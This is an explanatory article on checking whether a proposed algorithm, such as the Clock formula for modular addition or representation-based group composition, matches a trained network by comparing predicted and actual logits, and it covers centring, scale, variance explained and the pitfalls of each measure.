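# Testing whether a proposed algorithm matches a trained network by comparing predicted and actual logits

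## What it means for a trained network to match an algorithm

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the network gives the right answers, but nobody writes down the method it uses to reach them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method from the weights and the values the network computes along the way. Researchers usually end up with a proposed method, for instance that a network trained to add numbers does so by rotating points around a circle. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, says that researchers have too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. According to the survey, validating a hypothesis comes down to checking whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour.

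For some networks, researchers can measure numerically how well a proposed algorithm matches the network. If they can write the algorithm as a formula, the formula gives a score for every possible answer to every possible input. They can then compute all of these scores and compare them with the network's.

### Logits, softmax and the parts of a small network

These scores are the logits. A network that chooses among p possible answers outputs p of them for each input, and its answer is whichever has the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

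probability of answer j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_p))

Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the first answer a probability of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. Logits of 5, 3 and 3 give the same probabilities, because adding 3 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. This added constant is the per-input offset. Because it doesn't affect the probabilities, one direction in each list of p logits is unobservable, and only p − 1 meaningful ones remain (Lžičař, 2026, *Same Function, Different Mechanism*).

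Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss. For tasks of this kind, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. In the small example above, with the first answer correct, the loss is about 0.24. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, even long after the network gets every answer right. It depends on the wrong logits only through the sum of their exponentials, so very different sets of wrong logits can give the same loss.

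He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study a network small enough to describe in full. It takes two numbers, x and y. An embedding assigns each number a vector, in the simplest case a one-hot vector, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place belonging to that number. Each neuron of the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the entries of the two vectors and passes it through the ReLU function, which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. An output matrix then converts the hidden values into logits. In symbols,

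logits(x, y) = Σ_m ξ_m · ReLU(⟨h_x + h_y, θ_m⟩)

where h_x and h_y are the embeddings, θ_m holds the input weights of neuron m, and ξ_m is its list of p output weights. Every neuron therefore adds some multiple of one fixed pattern to the logits, and the input decides only how large the multiple is. Without the ReLU, the logits would be a function of x plus a function of y, with no interaction between the two. When He and colleagues removed it from a trained network with 23 possible answers, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 4.1 percent, about what guessing achieves.

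Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also have these parts. They add attention, which moves information between positions in the input, so the values computed at one position can depend on the symbols at others.

### Modular addition as the test case

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7. Interpretability researchers took up the task because of a puzzle about learning reported in *Grokking* (2022). Power and colleagues trained networks on part of the table of an operation such as addition or division modulo a prime, then tested them on the missing entries. Some networks mastered the training entries early, stayed near chance on the rest for a long time, and then improved abruptly, a pattern Power and colleagues called grokking. A network that fills in entries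 it has never seen must be doing something other than recalling them, which raised the question of how it computes the answers.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied that question for p = 113, using a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons trained on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. For each pair (a, b), the network outputs 113 logits, one for each candidate answer c, so its complete behaviour on the task is a 113 × 113 × 113 array of 1,442,897 numbers. An ordinary computer can hold the whole array, so researchers can check every input. With a language model, whose possible inputs are practically endless, they would have to rely on a sample being typical.

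The array also makes some hypotheses easy to refute if they are wrong. Suppose an algorithm computes each logit only from a + b − c, taken modulo p. Then all entries that share a value of a + b − c must be equal, so the nearly one and a half million entries should take at most 113 distinct values. Nanda and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this type, in which each logit is a sum of a few cosine waves in a + b − c that all peak where c is the right answer.

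### Same answers, same logits, same steps

A network matches an algorithm in the weakest sense if the two give the same answers, meaning that the highest logit falls on the same c for every input. A stronger claim is that all the logits agree, including those for wrong answers, apart from differences that carry no meaning. The strongest claim is that the network carries out the algorithm's steps, so that the algorithm's intermediate quantities exist inside the network and the later layers use them.

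Matching answers are weak evidence of matching logits. He et al. derived the logits of an idealised network for addition modulo p that squares its neurons' inputs instead of applying the ReLU and represents all frequencies equally. (A wave's frequency is the number of full cycles it makes as its argument runs through the p values.) For p = 23 and the inputs 3 and 8, the logits, up to a common factor, are 10.5 for the right answer, 11; 4.75 for 6 and 16, which are double the inputs; and −1 for every other answer. A program that adds the inputs modulo 23, then gives the sum a high logit and every other answer the same low logit, is also always right. No accuracy test could distinguish it from the idealised network, even though only the network gives 6 and 16 higher logits than the other wrong answers.

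The gap is just as visible in networks produced by ordinary training. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31 and fitted a trigonometric formula in a + b − c to their logits. They compared a standard training method with a modified one that gives every neuron a learning signal of equal size. For both methods, the formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly, but it accounted for only 0.57 of the variation in the logits under standard training and 0.42 under the modified method. Even when two networks differed only in their random starting weights, their logits correlated at no more than about 0.45, although both were almost perfectly accurate. Based on further checks, Sager and colleagues still conclude that all these networks run the same algorithm. They may well be right, but the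 formula doesn't account for about half of the variation in the logits, and this can't be seen from its perfect classification score.

Equal logits also don't show that a network follows the algorithm's steps. A table could store a separate list of logits for every pair (a, b), copied from the output of a formula. Its logits would match the formula's exactly, even though the table does no arithmetic. But editing one entry of the table affects only one pair, while editing the formula shifts the logits of every pair together. Lžičař counted the independent ways in which each mechanism's predictions can change, and got p²(p − 1) for the table and p − 1 for a shared rule that depends only on a + b − c. For p = 5, the counts are 100 and 4. He found these counts in trained networks, but at p = 5 and p = 7 he also found them in untrained ones. The counts describe which changes a researcher has chosen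 to allow, and cannot by themselves show what a network has learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One account of this system includes only A and another includes only B, and both predict every output correctly. But if B is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, while the account with only A predicts 0.

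A claim that a network follows an algorithm's steps also needs to define "step". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation is relative to a chosen level of abstraction, so one network can have several faithful interpretations. At one extreme, the network is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. Sager and colleagues distinguish the algorithm, which is the procedure that computes the function, from the circuit, which is how neurons carry it out. A claim about the algorithm's steps therefore doesn't specify which neurons perform them. By their measure, the same algorithm occupied the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer under standard training, and 254 under the modified method.

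Even when the level is fixed, more than one algorithm can match a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search through a tiny network trained on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are 56 ways to compute exclusive-or with logical formulas of limited depth. The search tested only two candidate algorithms against the network's internal values and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm.

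### Where the method comes from

Researchers were checking explanations of networks by rebuilding parts of them before the work on modular addition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and identified neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations. As the last of seven arguments for this reading, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their understanding of the original, and found that the result "significantly mimic[ked]" it. In the slides for a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gave this exercise as one answer to the question "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" A small Python program had filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then showed both sets of detectors the same synthetic curves,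 and the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. They compared the activations of neurons in the middle of a network, on a chosen family of stimuli.

For modular addition, researchers could compare the algorithm's outputs with the network's on every input. In their August 2022 post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum identified the trigonometric algorithm from a trained transformer's weights and fitted its formula to the logits. The 2023 paper is an expanded version of the post. In a later self-review attached to the post, Nanda called the work an important proof of concept and added that even this small model had details he and his co-workers had not fully understood.

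Researchers still compare theory and network in this way, though some of the comparisons are limited. *Assign and Add* (2026) compares the values of one hidden neuron, computed over all pairs of operands, with a theoretical construction for modular addition and finds a near-perfect match. This is good evidence about the neuron but much weaker evidence about the circuit it belongs to.

### The order of work

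A full test begins with a statement of the algorithm precise enough for someone else to compute with. The researcher uses it to calculate a predicted logit for each combination of a, b and c, taking from the network only the few quantities the algorithm leaves open, such as the strength of each cosine wave. The predicted and actual logits are rarely directly comparable, so the researcher then removes per-input offsets and decides how to handle scale. The usual measure of fit is the fraction of variance explained, which is the share of the variation in the network's logits that the predicted logits account for. Nanda and colleagues put it at 95 percent for their transformer. This figure averages over more than a million entries and can hide a systematic error, which is a reason to compare geometry as well, by checking whether inputs whose predicted logits lie close together also lie close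 together in the network's outputs.

Testing one candidate algorithm is not enough, because formulas for different algorithms can overlap so much that each fits the other's logits fairly well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists cases in which different research groups explained the same phenomenon in conflicting ways. The researcher therefore also has to run the strongest available rival through the same comparison.

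Interventions can test steps of a proposed algorithm that outputs alone can't confirm. Sager and colleagues ranked the 15 frequencies in their networks' input weights and deleted some of them. With standard training, keeping only the top eight preserved 97 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent for eight chosen at random. Removing the top eight reduced accuracy to 6 percent.

In the most demanding stage, the researcher builds an idealised model, a copy of the network with the weights that the explanation prescribes, and proves a bound on how far any of the real network's logits can be from the corresponding logit in the copy. The margin on an input is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. If the bound is less than half the idealised model's smallest margin, the real network must give the same answer as the idealised model on every input.

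## Deriving predicted logits from a proposed algorithm

To get predicted logits, a researcher has to write every step of the proposed algorithm as arithmetic. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues proposed for modular addition uses trigonometry, which leads to what researchers now call the Clock formula.

### The Clock formula

The algorithm places numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face with p hours. For a chosen frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/p. Since a and a + p land on the same point, adding the angles for a and b gives the point for the remainder of a + b after division by p. The network has to carry out three operations.

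The embedding turns a into the coordinates of its point on the circle, u(a) = cos(w_k a) and v(a) = sin(w_k a), and does the same for b. The attention and hidden layers then combine the two points using the angle-addition identities, which give the coordinates of a + b:

u(a+b) = u(a)·u(b) − v(a)·v(b)

v(a+b) = v(a)·u(b) + u(a)·v(b)

Each term multiplies a quantity from a by a quantity from b. A weighted sum can't do that, so this step needs the nonlinear part of the network. The output matrix finishes the calculation with one more identity:

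cos(w_k(a+b−c)) = u(a+b)·u(c) + v(a+b)·v(c)

For any given candidate answer c, u(c) and v(c) are constants, so the output matrix can store them as weights, and a weighted sum is enough. Adding up the key frequencies, each with its own amplitude α_k, gives the Clock formula:

predicted logit of c = Σ_k α_k · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

All the cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer. For wrong answers they take different values and partly cancel.

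The last identity applies only if the cosine and sine have equal strength in the network. If their strengths A and B differed, the logit would also contain the term (A−B)/2 · cos(w_k(a+b+c)), so it would no longer depend on a+b−c alone. Nanda and colleagues measured these strengths in the hidden layer of their transformer and found that both were 44.1 at frequency 14. The largest gap was at frequency 52, where the cosine had strength 63.0 and the sine 64.5. Even there, the extra term is about one percent as large as the cos(w_k(a+b−c)) term.

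### A worked example with seven numbers

For example, if p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the correct answer is 9 mod 7 = 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has coordinates (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 has (−0.901, −0.434). Up to rounding, the angle-addition identities give (−0.223, 0.975), which are the coordinates of 2. For the candidate c = 3, whose coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434), the final identity gives a logit of 0.623.

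The table lists the predicted logits for every candidate answer, starting with the right one. It shows them for each of the three possible frequencies and for the sum of all three with equal amplitudes.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
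| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest logit, with a margin of 0.377. Because 7 is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the same logits among the wrong answers. Each frequency therefore has different close competitors, and adding frequencies lowers all their logits relative to the correct answer's. Frequencies 1 and 2 together give a margin of 1.6, and all three give 3.5.

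The sum is exactly −0.5 for every wrong answer because of an identity set out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). If k runs from 0 to p − 1, the average of the complex waves exp(2πik(a+b−c)/p) is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other. For p = 7, the seven waves therefore add up to 7 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The wave with k = 0 always contributes 1, and the other six form pairs that add up to twice the sum of the three cosines. The cosines therefore sum to (7 − 1)/2 = 3 for the right answer and (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 for a wrong one.

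With p = 113, the margin of a single frequency is about 0.0015 per unit of amplitude. A network using only one frequency would therefore need an amplitude of about 6,500 to put the correct answer's logit 10 above its nearest competitor's. Using several frequencies reduces the amplitude needed.

### From addition to any finite group

The integers modulo p form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, in which combining a and b means performing one rearrangement after the other. In this group ab and ba can differ, so angles on a circle are no longer enough to represent the group.

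In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) replaced the angles with matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of the group. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. The character χ of an element is the trace of its matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries.

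Their algorithm, group composition via representations (GCR), turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by multiplying by ρ(c⁻¹) and taking the trace:

predicted logit of c = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)) = χ(abc⁻¹)

When c = ab, the product abc⁻¹ is the identity element, so its matrix is the d × d identity matrix and the logit, which is the trace, equals d. No other candidate can score higher. In a finite group, multiplying any element by itself enough times gives the identity, so every eigenvalue of its matrix is a complex number with absolute value 1. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, and it reaches d only if they all equal 1, which makes the matrix the identity matrix. A wrong candidate can tie with the right one if the representation assigns the identity matrix to more than one element.

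For rearrangements of five objects, the standard representation can identify the right answer alone, but the sign representation can't. The sign representation assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, so it gives the same top score to 60 of the 120 candidates. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices, and the trace is the number of objects left in place, minus one. Its logit is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for a wrong one, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are a single swap away from the right one. Adding the sign representation still helps, because it lowers the score of those answers and raises the margin from 2 to 3.

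The Clock formula is the special case of addition modulo p. The matrix for a is a rotation by the angle w_k·a:

ρ_k(a) = [cos(w_k a), −sin(w_k a); sin(w_k a), cos(w_k a)]

Multiplying two rotations adds their angles, and the inverse of c rotates backwards. The product of the rotations for a, b and the inverse of c therefore has trace 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is twice the Clock wave. The key frequencies of a network trained on addition thus correspond to the irreducible representations it uses.

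Researchers dispute whether networks trained on permutations follow the GCR steps. Chughtai and colleagues themselves note that, for matrices of real numbers, χ(abc⁻¹) equals χ((ab)⁻¹c), so a network could compute either product and output the same logits.

### Multiplication, with and without inverses

Multiplication modulo a prime looks harder than addition, and earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it use every frequency. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. For p = 7, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number except zero. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. We can multiply 2 by 6 by adding their exponents, 2 and 3, and looking up the number with exponent 5, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7.

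Nguyen applied the same idea to a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, where the powers of 3 also reach every nonzero number. If α, β and γ are the discrete logarithms of a, b and c, the Clock formula becomes

predicted logit of c = Σ_k A_k · cos(2πk(α+β−γ)/112)

With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's strength was spread almost evenly over all frequencies. When the numbers were ordered by discrete logarithm, it was concentrated at frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 for a concentrated one, rose from 0.07 to 0.58. In the new order, 496 of the 512 hidden neurons responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. Nguyen found the mechanism in about 80 percent of training runs with different random starting weights. This evidence comes from the embedding and the neurons,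 and although Nguyen derives the logit formula, he or she does not report fitting it to the network's logits.

The formula predicts that deleting the wave at 47 would give the right answer and its negative modulo 113 equal logits, which could be tested. Adding 56 to the exponent turns a number into its negative modulo 113. Because 112 isn't prime, some waves repeat in fewer than 112 steps, and those at 2, 8 and 56 all repeat after 56 steps. These three waves therefore have the same value at the right answer and its negative, so only the wave at 47 separates the two.

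When the modulus is composite, some elements have no inverse, and the GCR formula fails. Modulo 15, both 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 equal 12, so the first factor can't be recovered after multiplying by 3. 12 also has no inverse, so ρ(c⁻¹) is undefined for the candidate c = 12.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, repaired the formula by sorting the numbers according to the largest divisor they share with the modulus. Modulo 15, the numbers that share the divisor 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Among themselves they form a group in which 6 is the identity, since multiplying any of them by 6 changes nothing. Within this group, 12 does have an inverse, namely 3, because 12 · 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15. If c♯ is the local inverse of c, the new formula is

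predicted logit of c = χ(abc♯)

If a representation maps each number in this group to a rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees, the candidate answers 12, 9, 6 and 3 for 4 · 3 get logits of 2, 0, 0 and −2. The formula applies only to candidates in the same class as the right answer, and Chen and colleagues assume that the network has already identified that class by other means. Their construction also requires a modulus without repeated prime factors. Modulo 4, for example, 2 is the only number in its class, but 2 · 2 = 0 is outside it, so the class isn't a group.

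Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 165, taking the frequencies from its embedding. The predicted logits explained between 71.2 and 99.4 percent of the variance, depending on the class. The highest figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a class with only two members. After centring, each input in that class contributes a single independent number, and the formula only has to get its sign and typical size right. The lowest figure comes from the class of 80 numbers that have ordinary inverses, where the original GCR formula already applies. For inputs whose answer is in that class, the comparison leaves out the other 85 logits. They describe their evidence as only correlational.

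### Building the logits neuron by neuron

The Clock and GCR formulas describe the final logits and leave open how individual neurons produce them. A more detailed hypothesis specifies each neuron and predicts the logits by adding up the contributions. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) did this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained on addition modulo 97. Each idealised neuron has one frequency ν. Its weights for a follow a cosine wave shifted by a phase φ_a, its weights for b follow one shifted by φ_b, and its output weights follow one shifted by φ_a + φ_b. With A and B as the shifted angles of the two inputs, the neuron adds

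ReLU(cos A + cos B) · cos(A + B + Δ), where Δ = 2πν(c−a−b)/p

to the logit of c. For a single neuron, this depends heavily on the phases and often favours a wrong answer. To find the average over all phases, Swaroop rewrote cos A + cos B as 2cos((A+B)/2)·cos((A−B)/2). The ReLU keeps only the region where this product is positive, and integrating over it gives (4/3π²)·cos Δ, or about 0.135·cos Δ. So the average neuron contributes a Clock wave, and its amplitude comes out of the derivation.

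But averages are reliable only with many neurons. For the right answer, the standard deviation of one neuron's contribution is about 0.48, over three times its mean. Networks that Swaroop built from these waves answered 75 percent of inputs correctly with 128 neurons and 99.99 percent with 512. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for any nonzero frequencies and any odd prime modulus, the chance of a correct prediction approaches 1 as neurons are added. The Clock formula with a single such frequency gives the correct answer for every input, so the two kinds of prediction can differ greatly in a narrow network.

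The trained networks' input weights look more like square waves, which jump between two levels, than like cosines. Square input waves also give an average contribution proportional to cos Δ, with a larger amplitude of about 0.203. The two shapes can therefore be distinguished by comparing individual neurons but not by using a formula for the final logits.

The averaging also depends on a and b having separate phases. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, both inputs pass through the same weights, so their phases are equal. For neurons that square their input, averaging over phases then leaves

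cos²(w(x−y)/2) · cos(w(x+y−j))

for inputs x and y and candidate j. This equals half a Clock wave plus two quarter-strength waves, one peaking at 2x and the other at 2y. These waves are where the raised logits for 6 and 16 come from when the inputs are 3 and 8 and the modulus is 23. Adding neurons doesn't remove them. A factor that depends on the difference between the inputs is also what separates the Clock formula from its main rival, the Pizza formula.

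Swaroop then rebuilt trained networks from the idealised neurons, setting all amplitudes to 1 and taking each neuron's frequency and phases from a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. With ordinary training, networks rebuilt with cosine waves reached 99.96 percent accuracy on the pairs held out from training, compared with 99.98 percent for the originals. Swaroop also trained networks after replacing 30 percent of the training labels with random wrong ones. These networks got only 0.4 percent of the held-out pairs right, but their rebuilt versions, using square input waves, got 95.8 percent. The corrupted networks therefore contain usable frequencies and phases, but the rebuilt versions can't have the same logits as the originals, because they give different answers on almost all of the held-out pairs. High accuracy in a rebuilt network is evidence of a match only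 if the original gives the same outputs.

The method failed on networks that used the smooth tanh function in place of ReLU. These networks learned the task with 99.6 percent accuracy, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8 percent. The output phase equalled φ_a + φ_b in some neurons and differed from it by a half turn in others, which reverses the sign of those neurons' contributions to the logits. Swaroop concludes that the tanh networks run a somewhat different algorithm.

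Neuron-level formulas usually assume one frequency per neuron, which also needs checking. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a follow-up to their work on addition, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any finite group, neurons that square their input each settle on a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate under an idealised form of training on the complete table. The proof doesn't carry over to ReLU neurons in general. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single ReLU neuron need not lead to a single frequency. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, a simple expression in one frequency explained over 85 percent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, so a prediction that treats the other 79 in the same way will be wrong about them.

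### Which quantities the hypothesis fixes

The Clock hypothesis specifies each wave's shape, peak position and dependence on a+b−c. It also specifies that the network uses only a few frequencies, but not which ones or how strong each is. Nanda and colleagues took the frequencies from the weights. Six stood out in the embedding, and five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) also appeared in the matrix that turns hidden values into logits. They then fitted the five amplitudes by least squares, which minimises the total squared difference between predicted and actual logits.

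The formula has only five adjustable amplitudes for 1,442,897 logits, so they are unlikely to be fitting noise. The choice of frequencies matters more. For p = 113 there are 56 possible frequencies, and a sum of all 56 cosines with free amplitudes, plus a constant, can reproduce any function of a+b−c that gives the same value to c values equally far above and below the right answer. This includes the logits of the ordinary addition program described earlier, which scores all wrong answers equally and uses no trigonometry. A perfect fit with 56 frequencies would therefore be weak evidence about the algorithm. With only five, the formula could explain at most 5/56, or 9 percent, of the variation in that program's logits, because all 56 cosines are equally strong in them. The 95 percent that Nanda and colleagues found is informative because they used so few frequencies.

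A researcher could also choose the frequencies by finding the strongest waves in the logits. Chughtai and colleagues chose their key representations this way, keeping any whose similarity to the logits exceeded 0.005. This leaves little room for choice with rearrangements of five objects, because there are only six nontrivial representations to consider. With 56 frequencies, it guarantees that the formula contains the waves that fit best. The score still measures how well a few waves account for the logits, but it no longer tests whether the researcher knew which waves to expect. Reading the frequencies from the embedding does test this, because the embedding comes before all the computation that the formula is meant to describe.

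If the weights aren't available, the researcher can choose frequencies using some input pairs and measure the fit on the others. This guards against frequencies that fit the first set of pairs only by chance. It is a weaker test than reading the frequencies from the weights, because the logits for both sets come from the same output layer and will share any regularity that the algorithm doesn't explain.

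Fitting the amplitudes by least squares adjusts the predicted logits to the overall size of the real ones, so the fit can't test whether the hypothesis predicts that size correctly. The fit can also return a negative amplitude, which would make a wave lower the right answer's logit instead of raising it. That would improve the fit while contradicting the Clock hypothesis, so the signs of the fitted amplitudes need checking along with the share of variance they explain.

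## Preparing the logits and measuring how closely they agree

Before comparing a formula's logits with a network's, a researcher has to remove the differences that don't affect the probabilities and decide how to handle the rest.

### Offsets that matter and offsets that don't

The Clock formula's logits for each input always add up to zero, because each wave completes a whole number of cycles over the p candidate answers. A network's logits usually don't, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits doesn't change the loss. To remove this constant, the researcher subtracts the mean of an input's p logits from each of them, and does the same to the predicted logits if they don't already add up to zero.

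Without centring, even a perfect formula can have a low R². Suppose a network's logits are exactly cos(w(a+b−c)) plus an offset that varies from input to input with a variance of 1. The wave has a variance of 0.5, so the formula explains only 0.5/1.5, or one third, of the total variance. Centring removes the offset and raises R² to 1. The fitted amplitude is 1 in both cases, because the wave sums to zero over c and the offset therefore doesn't affect the fit.

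Trained networks do produce offsets. When Sager and colleagues switched to AdamW, a training method that applies weight decay directly to the weights, 20 to 50 neurons in the first hidden layer became active on every input and added a constant to all the logits. Deleting these neurons changed the logits a lot, which made the neurons look important, but replacing each one's activation with its average changed test accuracy by at most 0.003.

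Softmax doesn't cancel a constant that is added to an answer's logit on every input. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, subtracted both this kind of constant and the kind softmax cancels when they re-measured the transformer that Nanda and colleagues released. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, show how much subtracting the answer constants can hide. In one of their networks, a single update to the output weights cut test accuracy from 100 percent to 0.93 percent. The part of the update that added a fixed constant to each answer's logit had the same effect on its own. A researcher who subtracts answer means should therefore also report how large they were.

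### Scale

Rescaling the logits changes the probabilities, unlike adding the same offset to all of them. Doubling logits of 2, 0 and 0 raises the first answer's probability from 0.79 to 0.96. But most formulas don't predict the scale, which depends on details of training. Sager and colleagues trained some networks with deep feedback control, which replaces the usual gradients with signals from a feedback controller. In these networks, the right answer's logit exceeded the highest wrong answer's by only 0.54 on average, compared with 5.02 under standard training, although all the networks were at least 97 percent accurate. Yet the trigonometric formula explained 0.90 of the variance in the feedback-trained networks and 0.57 in the others.

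It therefore makes sense to fit the scale if the hypothesis doesn't predict it, and to fix it at the predicted value if it does. If the researcher can read the relative strengths of the waves from the weights, they only need to fit a single multiplier for the whole formula. This tests those relative strengths, which fitting a separate amplitude for each wave would not do.

### All inputs or held-out inputs

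For a small network the researcher can use every input, but a single average would mix training and held-out inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained on 3,830 pairs and held out 8,939. A network may also have memorised answers to its training pairs, and no function of a+b−c will predict the logits for those answers, so the fit on each set is worth reporting separately.

With the Clock formula the researcher can go further, because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over the p candidates, meaning that their products sum to zero. Each input therefore yields its own estimate of every amplitude:

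α_k(a, b) = (2/p) · Σ_c z_c · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

where z_c is the network's logit for c. If the formula is right, these estimates should be nearly equal for all pairs. If they are higher on training pairs, memorised answers are contributing to them. A fit to all inputs at once returns only the average.

### Separating a rule from memorised answers

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, tried to measure the two contributions separately for addition modulo 113. They wrote all of a network's logits as one list Z of 113³ numbers. For each of the 56 frequencies they made a list of the same length from cos(w_k(a+b−c)) and scaled it to length 1, giving u_k. They then split the logits into two parts:

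Z_trig = Σ_k (Z · u_k) u_k

Z_mem = Z − Z_trig

The first part is the best approximation to the logits that the 56 waves can provide. Varma and colleagues attributed everything else to memorisation, hypothesising that no third mechanism mattered for the loss. They also used the split to select networks that had memorised very little, keeping those where more than 95 percent of the logits' norm (their length as a vector) came from the trigonometric part.

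They call the method an imperfect proxy. On training pairs, memorising the answer and computing it both raise the same logit, so the projection counts some of the memorised signal as trigonometric. This is probably why, in some of their networks, the supposedly memorised part gave large negative logits to the right answers for training pairs.

A lookup table shows how large the error can get. Suppose the table stores 30 percent of all pairs, and outputs 1 for the right answer to a stored pair and 0 for everything else. Apart from a small constant, the projection replaces each logit with the average of all logits that have the same value of a+b−c. The right answer's logit becomes 0.3 for every pair, including pairs the table doesn't store. The "trigonometric part" of the table is therefore 100 percent accurate and accounts for 30 percent of the variation in the table's logits, although the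 table does no trigonometry.

Janati and colleagues prove a similar result for a filter that keeps every wave in a+b, and the effect also occurs in real networks. Early in training, one of their transformers answered 0.30 percent of held-out pairs correctly. After filtering, it answered 95.14 percent of all pairs correctly. The filter had averaged over inputs with the same answer, which is most of what solving the task requires.

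### The measures of agreement

Let z stand for the network's logits and ẑ for the predicted ones, both centred for each input. The fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σz²

with sums over every a, b and c. It is 1 for an exact match and 0 for a formula that does no better than predicting zero everywhere. If the scale is fixed in advance, it can be negative.

Multiplying all the predicted logits by the same positive factor doesn't change the correlation r between the two sets. If the researcher fits that factor by least squares, the FVE equals r², which is the usual R². If the researcher instead standardises both sets, dividing each by its own standard deviation, and computes the FVE without fitting a factor, it equals 2r − 1. The two figures are close when the match is good (0.81 and 0.80 for r = 0.9) but far apart when it is weak. For example, the correlation of 0.446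 between Sager and colleagues' networks corresponds to an R² of 0.20 but a standardised FVE of −0.11. Researchers who report "variance explained" should therefore state which figure they mean.

Answer agreement is the share of inputs for which the predicted and actual logits are highest for the same candidate. When the network is always right, this equals the formula's accuracy.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares probabilities. If P_c and Q_c are the probabilities that the network's and the formula's logits give to answer c, the divergence for one input is

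KL = Σ_c P_c · log(P_c / Q_c)

and the researcher averages it over inputs. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical. For a confident network, however, it contains almost no information about the wrong answers. If a network gives them a total probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, a program that spreads the same total evenly over 112 wrong answers has a divergence of at most about 10⁻⁶, however uneven the network's own wrong logits are. The measure is more useful for networks trained to be less certain. Lžičař, for example, trained his on targets that gave the right answer a probability of about 0.83 when p was 5.

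Finally, the researcher can replace the real logits with the predicted ones and recompute the loss. This measures how well the formula does the task, which is related to but different from how well it matches the network.

| Measure | Changes with per-input offsets? | Changes with scale? | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
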